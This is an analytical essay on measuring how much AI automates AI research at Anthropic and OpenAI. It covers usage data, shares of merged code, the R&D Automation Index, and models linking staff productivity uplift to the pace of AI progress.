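Over the seven months, fixing code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21% and data analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20%. Claude may have been producing fewer bugs or repairing them within the session that created them, or new users may have come with different work.

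The study's most direct evidence on research automation is its measure of who makes the decisions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. If AI researchers work the same way, Claude does much of the implementation while people still mostly choose the experiments. Some of the attributions must be debatable, however. When Claude proposes two approaches and the user picks one, both have contributed to the plan.

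Claude also does more per prompt for users with more expertise in the task at hand. Claude rated this expertise on a five-point scale, separately from general coding skill, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing Python. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work and the people. Each step up the scale added 9% to the number of actions when the kind of work, its value, the month, the occupation and the model family were held constant. Four steps therefore add about 41%, compared with a 140% difference in the raw figures.

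More expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that it had achieved its aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. Over 90% of sessions in the more expert groups succeeded at least partly. But the classifiers judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert when things go well.

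### Longer requests to Codex

OpenAI has published comparable figures for Codex, its coding agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

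These are big increases, but they count users with "at least one" long request, and people who use Codex more often are more likely to send one. Suppose 1% of all requests are that long. Someone who sends two requests a month has a 2% chance of sending a long one, and someone who sends thirty has a 26% chance. More frequent use could explain part of the increase, but requests per user would have to rise fifteenfold to explain all of it, which seems unlikely.

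The time estimates are rough as well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact". Johnston and colleagues tested the estimator on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. Codeforces problems are short and self-contained, so this is weak evidence of how well the estimator handles a vague request in a large codebase. The usage data came from 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train on their data.

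The figures mainly measure what people ask for. A request for a day's work counts the same whether the user gets a finished application or something useless. People would probably stop sending such requests if they always failed, so the trend is some evidence that Codex can do more, though weaker evidence than a success rate would be.

### Capability, trust, product and task

Model capability must account for some of these trends, because users would not keep delegating day-long tasks to a model that could not complete hour-long ones. The clearest evidence in the Claude Code data is that success rates in sessions that produced code also rose between October and April, though users may have become better at giving instructions over those seven months.

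Capability is only part of the explanation. Johnston and colleagues point out that if it were all that mattered, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways. In June 2026, 17.3% of active users with organisational accounts used Codex, against fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts. About a third of Codex users outside OpenAI ran more than one agent at once during a week that month, compared with nearly nine in ten of OpenAI's own staff. Turn length doesn't reflect how many agents someone runs at once, so it misses that a person with five agents working for ten minutes each is delegating more than a person with one agent working for twenty.

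Product design matters too. Claude Code sessions rate higher on autonomy than chat and Cowork sessions, even with the same model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates Claude Code higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. But people who want to hand over a task may choose Claude Code, so the comparison does not separate the product's effect from its users' intentions.

Trust is harder to isolate. A user who turns on automatic approval may have learned that Claude is reliable, or she may be tired of approving each action or have moved to a project where mistakes matter less. Anthropic suggests that people used Claude Code for more hobby projects over the holidays, which could have lengthened the longest turns without anyone trusting Claude more.

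Developers could separate these causes better than they have so far. Anthropic can link Claude Code sessions, so it could compare the same users doing the same kind of work in the weeks before and after a new model's release, with the product's settings unchanged. It could also change the default approval setting for a random group of users while keeping everyone on the same model. Without comparisons like these, usage data can show that people are delegating more work, but not how much of the increase comes from better models.

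### Researchers outside AI companies

Only a small part of Codex use outside OpenAI looks like AI research. Johnston and colleagues classified users by their requests and put machine-learning and AI engineers at 5% of organisational accounts and 6% of individual ones, and research engineers at 0.5% and 1%. Many of the AI engineers may be adding a chatbot to a product rather than developing new models. Overall growth in Codex use is also a poor guide to growth in this group, because use is growing faster in other professions. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that, since February, weekly enterprise users had multiplied by 108 in legal work and by 5 in engineering.

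Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that research tasks among knowledge workers were growing by 37% a week, but "research" here may not mean scientific research. In the classification that Johnston and colleagues use, it means searching the web, looking through internal documents, or studying markets and competitors. If OpenAI used the same categories for the figure Axios reported, the growth was in this kind of information gathering, and scientific experiments would mostly be counted under coding or data analysis.

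Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) offers a more direct view of scientists, though not of AI researchers. It surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Among the agent users, 97% had AI write code for analysing data.

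The true share among social scientists was probably lower at the time, because the survey attracted people who were curious about the tools. An MIT recruitment notice, apparently for this survey, offered half of the participants two months of Claude Code on accounts donated by Anthropic. But the survey covered only command-line agents, so it missed people who used agents only through desktop apps.

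Agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same field and at the same career stage, and starting about 10% more empirical projects. They did not submit more new papers to journals. Agents may help more with starting a project than with finishing it, or the papers may not have had time to reach a journal. More productive researchers may also have been the first to adopt agents. The survey is the first wave of a randomised experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code, which should help separate the agent's effect from differences in who chooses to use one.

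## Developers' records of their own research

AI companies can study their own researchers more closely than they can study any customer, because they can use internal records to trace a request to its result. The simplest figure they publish from these records is the share of code that AI writes.

### Shares of code

Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026 to Claude, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) put AI's share of Google's code at 50%, and Google has since reported a share of 75% for new code.

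A code change is "merged" when a company adds it to its shared codebase. A programmer first makes the change in a private copy of the code and proposes it to colleagues. The company merges it if it passes automated tests and a reviewer approves it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws.

Researchers often don't merge code they write to plot one graph or try one idea, so a share of merged code covers work that somebody wanted to keep but misses much of the code closest to research. It can also include product code, such as code for the Claude.ai website, that does little to improve the next model.

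To attribute merged code, a company has to trace each line to the person or tool that produced it. A coding agent can sign its changes, or the company can match lines in the agent's log to lines that later appear in the codebase. Some code is hard to attribute with either method. An engineer may paste in a function from a chat window, so that it looks hand-typed. She may rewrite half of what Claude produced, or Claude may reformat a thousand lines that she wrote. The share also depends on whether a company counts characters accepted from autocomplete or lines written by an agent, so Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% do not necessarily represent similar levels of AI use.

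Anthropic considers its own figure conservative for two reasons. Its tracing misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and some of the lines it can't trace to Claude were generated by other software, not written by people. Suppose the company merges 1,000 lines. It traces 800 to Claude and misses another 50 that Claude wrote. Code generators produced 100, and people typed the last 50. The published share would be 80%, but Claude would have written 85% of all the lines and 94% of those written by either Claude or a person.

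### The 90% claim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's leaders later publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's own code. People have since argued about whether that estimate was true and whether it mattered.

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic says the leaders' 90% figure is higher than the measured 80% because it includes scripts and experimental code, while the measured share covers only lines merged to production. The Decoder used the higher figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and The Next Web used the lower one in its own.

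The explanation is plausible, since people are probably more willing to let an agent write a throwaway script than code that customers depend on. But it leaves outsiders with two imperfect figures. The 90% covers more of the code that researchers write but is an executive's estimate, and the 80% comes from a count that leaves out much of that code.

The dispute over whether it would matter if AI wrote 90% of code is about the value of the extra code. A post from Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even then, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that is worth very little. One reader objected that engineers at good companies remain responsible for what they submit, so this could be true only if the quality of merged code had dropped sharply. The reader would be surprised if productivity less than quadrupled.

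The objection is strong against the idea that Claude fills the codebase with junk, but weaker against the possibility that the extra code works and isn't worth much, like a tidier internal dashboard. Anthropic's view in August 2026 was closer to Redwood's guess, although it concerned research as a whole. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed a "large majority" of merged production code to Claude in that month's Risk Report, but did not find that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

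### Eight times as much code per engineer

A share can rise because Claude writes more or because people write less, so the total matters too. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times the daily amount of code that was usual in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. (The essay's introduction compares the eightfold rise with 2021–2025 instead, which would be a slightly higher baseline.)

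Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. An agent may write 400 lines of tests where a person would have written 50. It may also write a new function when a similar one already exists. An engineer who deletes the duplicate reduces the line count.

Some of the additional code is useful and would not otherwise have been written. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

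The eightfold figure suggests that Claude's true share of the code is probably well above 80%. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost none of them by Claude, would now merge 800, with up to 160 not attributed to Claude. If she wrote all 160 by hand, she would be writing more code by hand than before she had an agent. That is hard to believe, since one Anthropic employee quoted in the essay had not written any code for about five months. More likely, many of the 160 lines come from code generators or from Claude without attribution. These figures don't measure how much faster research goes as a result, since code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

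### Success and judgement in staff sessions

Line counts don't show whether the agent solved the problem, so Anthropic has a Claude model judge its staff's Claude Code sessions, which it divides into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

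One open-ended task began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

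The success rate depends on staff noticing mistakes. Engineers who have come to trust Claude may read its work less carefully and correct it less, which would raise the rate even if the work had not improved. They may also have learned which problems to bring to it. But habits would have to change a great deal to produce a 50-point rise, so much of the rise probably reflects better models.

Choosing what to try next is central to research, and Anthropic tested how well its models do this using its own researchers' sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments at which someone investigating a problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, took an unproductive detour. It showed models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better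 choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the person's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of good and bad human choices, a model that scored 20% on the good ones and 64% on the bad ones would beat the person about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is also uncertain, since each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. And the judge rated suggestions that nobody carried out. Even so, the result suggests that by spring 2026 a researcher who felt stuck would often have benefited from asking Claude.

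### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

None of these figures covers research as a whole. Covering it all requires listing what researchers do and recording how much of each task AI performs. Epoch AI published a first attempt in June 2026, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the stages of the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers training models and serving them to users, including monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of machines working, and keeping the models customers use stable and fast.

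Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming. It split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times, and it tried to separate decisions that need "taste", such as whether to try a training method at a larger scale. It then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. Anthropic later adopted this scale and calls its steps Automation Levels (AL0 to AL5).

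| Level | What AI does | Example: looking after a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts herself |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups or brainstorming, without changing how people work | She asks what a warning message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the error rate |
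| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI investigates each cause she suggests |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI finds the fault and proposes a repair for approval |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI repairs the run without asking |

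Anthropic's September 2026 figures depend mostly on the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose the error rate of a training run starts to climb overnight. At AL3, the engineer asks Claude to check the latest batches of data for corruption, and Claude finds some bad files. She then asks it to compare two earlier saved copies of the model, decides which one to restart from, and has Claude write the commands.

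At AL4, she asked Claude that afternoon to keep the run healthy. Claude notices the climb, finds the bad files, compares the saved copies and recommends restarting from one of them. She reads the recommendation and either approves it or tells Claude to go back one more copy. Claude may run the same commands at both levels, but at AL3 she decides each step, while at AL4 she checks Claude's plan.

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. It also warns that adding them up may mislead, because some tasks may never need automating. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what an experiment showed, but AI systems may share results in other ways. If future systems make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, a list of human tasks could miss that progress entirely.

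### How Anthropic builds the R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied the scale to its own staff's work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the main steps.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a tree with 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the most specific categories of work, with an average of about 40 sampled tasks each, and the other 164 are broader headings. Anthropic's tree is based on records of what researchers did, which makes it more realistic than Epoch AI's earlier approach of starting with a list of what they ought to be doing. However, it can only include work that somebody wrote down.

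Next, a Claude agent investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did. A separate Claude model then used this information to assign an Automation Level. Although the model that gathers the evidence doesn't also grade it, both models may share the same blind spots. If an engineer posts "Claude fixed the data loader" on Slack without mentioning the two hours she spent steering it, both may conclude that Claude led the work.

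Anthropic then has to combine the ratings into percentages, and the result depends on how much weight each task gets. Consider a small lab whose staff did three kinds of work last month:

- 60 log clean-ups that took ten minutes each, all at AL4
- 30 model tests that took two hours each, all at AL3
- 10 plans for future training runs that took twenty hours each, all at AL2

AI led 60% of the lab's work when measured by number of tasks, a third by number of categories, and about 4% by working hours. A reader who doesn't know how a 26% share was weighted can't tell whether it means a quarter of the staff's time or much less.

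*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a chart of the index that begins in August 2025, eleven months before the work records that supplied the tasks, so Anthropic had to estimate the earlier levels after the fact. People may have written about AI less in old Slack threads without using it less, and a model reading those threads would then place the work at too low a level.

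The choice of month also affects which tasks are in the tree. By July 2026, Anthropic's agents were doing a lot of work that nobody would have done by hand, so a list from July includes more of that work than a list from January would.

Comparing the two lists shows how much new tasks contribute to the rise. If Claude leads a similar share of the tasks on both lists by August, it has taken over work that people used to direct. If it leads a much smaller share of the January tasks, part of the rise comes from new tasks that exist only because Claude does them cheaply.

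### From under 1% to 26%

Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. The work Claude led was at AL4, so more than 64% was at AL3, where Claude did large chunks of the work while a person told it what to do next.

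According to Mint, AL5 would require an AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. An Anthropic project from April 2026 came close to this but fell short. Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents designed all of their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

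The index counts tasks above the AL4 line, which is partly why the jump from 1% to 26% looks like a sudden takeover. If Claude's independence across tasks follows a bell curve, the whole curve has to move by about 1.7 standard deviations to produce that jump. This is a big change in six months, but it is spread across all of the work, and many tasks would have been approaching the line for some time.

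The same reasoning makes the index hard to extrapolate. Another shift of that size would put about 85% of the work at AL4 or above by February 2027, whereas a straight line through the February and August figures would give about 51%. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These projections all rest on little data. Todd may be right, but tasks that depend on judgement may take longer to automate than the rest.

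The index also doesn't measure speed. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the results the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They clearly indicate that AI does much of the work, but not whether this makes development faster.

### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

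Even a modest error rate would matter, because so much of the work is at AL3, just below AL4. If the rater mistakes one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4, about 7 of the 26 percentage points at AL4 are errors. The February figure is some evidence against a constant error rate this high. If much of the work was already at AL3 that month, the rater would have put several percent of it at AL4 instead of less than 1%. The error rate could still have grown since then, for instance because staff began to give Claude more credit in their messages.

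The best check would be to have engineers rate a few hundred of their own tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and to publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed, with separate results for distinguishing AL3 from AL4.

*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, concludes that outsiders would need a common method and a check of the rating model, either by a third party or with another company's model. Anthropic held a workshop where outside experts looked for weaknesses in its proposals. It also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, whose work would include monitoring the index.

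Anthropic published the index alongside data on its computing power, which allow a rough cross-check. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI R&D and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. If AI-driven R&D is part of the total, it can't have used much more than half of the computing power. If it had used 60%, its safety work would have come to 7.2% of the total, more than the 6% Anthropic found for all safety work.

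This limit is approximate, because Anthropic describes both percentages as conservative estimates and "AI-driven" may not mean exactly AL4. It is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, but would be hard to reconcile with a claim that AI already directs most of Anthropic's experiments.

About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. This figure is easier to misread. It is not equivalent to a research staff of 30,000, because an agent may be rerunning a failed test or waiting for a job to finish. It also doesn't show how closely people supervise the agents. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These checks are for dangerous behaviour and are separate from an engineer's review of whether an agent's experiment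 made sense.

Anthropic intends to keep publishing the index. On 5 November, McCandlish said the company would share its own analysis of the speed of its AI progress "in the coming weeks", ETV Bharat reported.

### OpenAI's measurements

In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express, the company describes its progress towards that goal as strong.

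The post also includes data on how much help the intern needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still required human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with the milestone, since an intern can be useful without improving every month, but it counts against treating the milestone as proof that automation is speeding up.

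In November, OpenAI released a different kind of internal record, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. A model reads a passage it has not seen in training and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that follow. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4, and about 2.2 for the latest models.

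Perplexity measures the result of research, so a lower value could come from AI researchers, human researchers or a bigger computer. It also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Perplexity is even harder to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and longer tokens are harder to predict.

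### Why the two companies' figures don't compare

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's "more than half" don't show which company is ahead, because the figures have different denominators. Anthropic's is a share of all the AI R&D work it measured, including work that people did with little help from AI. OpenAI's is a share only of successful tasks of a certain length that someone gave to an agent.

The second figure leaves out tasks that agents failed and tasks that staff did without them. Suppose OpenAI's staff give agents 100 tasks of four to eight hours, and the agents succeed at 60, 35 of them with human intervention. More than half of the successes needed help, which matches the published description. The agents completed 25 tasks alone, a quarter of those they attempted. If staff also did 400 tasks of similar length without agents, AI completed only 5% of the total alone, but OpenAI's figure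 would not change.

The companies also draw the line between human and AI work in different places. AL4 allows a person to correct the AI along the way, so a task that needed intervention at OpenAI could still count as AI-led at Anthropic. OpenAI's research intern works "under human direction", which could mean AL3 or AL4 depending on how closely people direct it.

The engineer whose training run went wrong overnight approved Claude's plan but told Claude to restart from an earlier copy of the model. On Anthropic's scale, this counts as a task that Claude led. If OpenAI counts an instruction like hers as an intervention, it would record the same work as a success in which the agent needed help.

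## From a share of the work to faster research

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026. If this is a share of working time, and Claude makes that part go ten times as fast, research at the company would go only about 1.3 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before.

### Amdahl's law

This calculation uses Amdahl's law, which computer engineers developed to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Let *a* be the fraction of working time that people spent, before they had AI, on the tasks it now speeds up. Let *k* be how many times faster those tasks have become. Work that used to take an hour now takes (1 − a) + a/k hours, so the overall speed-up is:

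1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If AI speeds up 26% of the work tenfold (a = 0.26, k = 10), the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.74 + 0.026), or about 1.3. Even if that 26% took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.35, because the other 74% would take as long as before. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the overall speed-up is about 5.3, but if it speeds up the same 90% only twofold, the result is about 1.8.

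A published share doesn't determine *k*. For staff, *k* depends on how much of their own time a task still takes, which isn't the same as how long the agent runs. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) says one would need to record how long a person spends prompting, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand, and suggests using screen recordings or detailed logs from a code editor.

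A published share also can't be used directly as *a*. In the small lab described earlier, AI led 60% of the tasks, a third of the categories and about 4% of the hours. If AI does its tasks ten times as fast, putting these shares into the formula gives speed-ups of 2.2, 1.4 and less than 1.04. Hours are the only right unit, but even they mislead if they are measured after AI has arrived. If staff now spend 26 of every 100 hours on tasks that AI has made ten times faster, those tasks would once have taken 260 hours, and all the work together 334. The speed-up is therefore 3.3, rather than the 1.3 that the formula gives for a share of 26%. This holds only if the staff would have done all of that work by hand.

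Shares of code and of conversations are even further from *a*. Writing code is only part of an engineer's week, and a conversation counts once whether it replaces a minute of searching or a week of analysis. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) takes experiments in which programmers finished tasks 21–55% faster and multiplies those figures by an AI use rate of 30%, for an overall effect of 6.3–16.5%. This is reasonable only if the use rate is close to a share of time.

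### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law applies when people keep doing the same work, but when AI makes some tasks take less time, people also do more of them. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes "current work acceleration" from "serial labor acceleration". The first is how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI. The second is how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI.

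AI can speed up a researcher's work by much more than it raises the work's value. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 32 of them on her main project, where AI makes her 1.5 times as fast, so she does what would take 48 hours without it. In the other eight, she has Claude build charts and tidy old scripts. This would have taken 160 hours by hand, but it is worth only as much to her as 12 hours of unaided work on the main project. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 208 hours, 5.2 times as long, but its value to her equals only 60 hours of unaided work on the main project, 1.5 times what she could do in a week without AI.

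A reader of Redwood Research's post objected that the fraction of work done by AI has the same flaw, because it doesn't account for how AI changes what a company does. Anthropic tried to avoid the problem in its staff poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, but respondents still had to imagine doing those projects without AI.

People seem to move towards work that AI makes easier. GitHub gave its Copilot coding assistant for free to developers on one side of a cutoff in an internal ranking. Hoffmann and colleagues compared developers just either side of the cutoff, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they found coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of activity, while project management fell by 10. The data end in July 2024, before coding agents, and some of the lost project management may have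 been unnecessary. Still, one can't assume that the time AI saves on code goes into thinking about research.

Surveys can avoid some of this by asking people about the value of their work instead of its amount. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR is sceptical of the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they knew of past gaps between how much AI seemed to help and how much it actually helped.

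Time spent on review also limits the speed-up. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours a week writing code and 10 hours reviewing it, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The formula gives a speed-up of 3.1, and she now spends about 31 of her 40 hours on review. If AI's code takes twice as long to review, because it is longer or because nobody knows it from having written it, the speed-up drops to 1.7.

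### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic to estimate how much more research each person produces. His argument depends on how easily code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work.

A researcher who can have ten experiments coded in an hour may run all ten instead of thinking hard about which one to run, so code substitutes for thought. But if each experiment needs an afternoon of careful interpretation, more code is of little use without more time to interpret the results, and code and thought are complements. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

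Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as before 2025, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. He also assumes that they divide their time to get the most research done. In the simplest case, σ = 1, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

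For other values of σ, let *k* again be the speed-up per hour of coding, and let U be the researcher's overall uplift. The model then has two equations:

- U = (½k^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))
- Rise in code output = k^σ × U^(1−σ)

Setting the rise in code output to eight and solving for *k* and U gives:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
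| 0.25 | 270 | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. If code and other work are complements, researchers would have spent less time coding as it got faster, so producing eight times as much code would have required coding to become much more than eight times as fast. That would have freed nearly half their week for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers would have spent more time coding, and part of the eightfold rise would come from the extra hours. Kwa finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times as fast or takes up less than 17% of staff time, so he rules out values of σ below about 0.5.

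This is a clever way to avoid needing to know σ, but the result depends heavily on the eightfold rise in code. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which Kwa treats as a rough central guess, the real rise is 4.4-fold and the simplest model gives an uplift of 2.1.

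Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier.

His colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and half of the code has very little value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold, and the simplest model gives an uplift of only 1.6. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions or conclusion.

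The assumption that people divide their time well is also doubtful. In the METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. But people may also write more code simply because coding has become more fun.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, not counting any help AI gives with work other than code. His argument makes it hard to dismiss the eightfold figure as padding, since an uplift close to 1 would require nearly all of the new code to be worthless. The argument is weaker evidence that the uplift is above 2 rather than, say, 1.6. Anthropic could narrow the range by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code, then comparing how much of each remains.

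### How much uplift would double the pace

AI research uses computing power as well as staff time, so even a well-measured uplift in staff productivity is not the same as a speed-up in AI progress. In April 2026, Anthropic and Redwood Research came to very different views of how productivity uplift relates to the pace of progress.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported the staff survey's fourfold productivity uplift, but put the effect on overall progress well below a doubling. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace this way would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which implies about a fortyfold uplift. It has not published the calculation behind this estimate. It also described the acceleration as concentrated in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement.

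Redwood Research thinks an uplift of about 5 would be enough. In its model, the speed of AI R&D is (staff uplift)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. If staff become four times as fast and computing power stays the same, R&D goes about 2.15 times as fast. The model attributes two thirds of AI progress to this research and the other third to training models on more computing power, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

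Most of the disagreement could come from the first exponent. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the results of Redwood's model for that range and for 0.25, roughly the value that would make Anthropic's figure of 40 correct.

| Exponent on staff uplift | Pace of progress at 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
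| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's estimate is thus just outside the range Redwood allows. The estimate would make sense if chips were so scarce that faster staff mostly added to the experiments waiting to run. But Redwood's central estimate is not an outlier among public models. According to Redwood, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a requirement of about 8.

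Anthropic and Redwood may also mean different things by uplift. If staff answered the survey by estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI, a reported uplift of 4 could correspond to a serial labour acceleration of 1.5, as it nearly does for the researcher with the charts. Redwood would accept Anthropic's statement if it meant only that progress might double once the survey result reached 40. Redwood's guess of 1.55 for the true uplift gives a pace of about 1.2 in its model, so it agrees with Anthropic that progress had not doubled but disagrees about how far away a doubling is. If Redwood came to believe the true uplift was 4, it would halve its median estimate of the time until AI matches people at AI R&D, from five years to two and a half.

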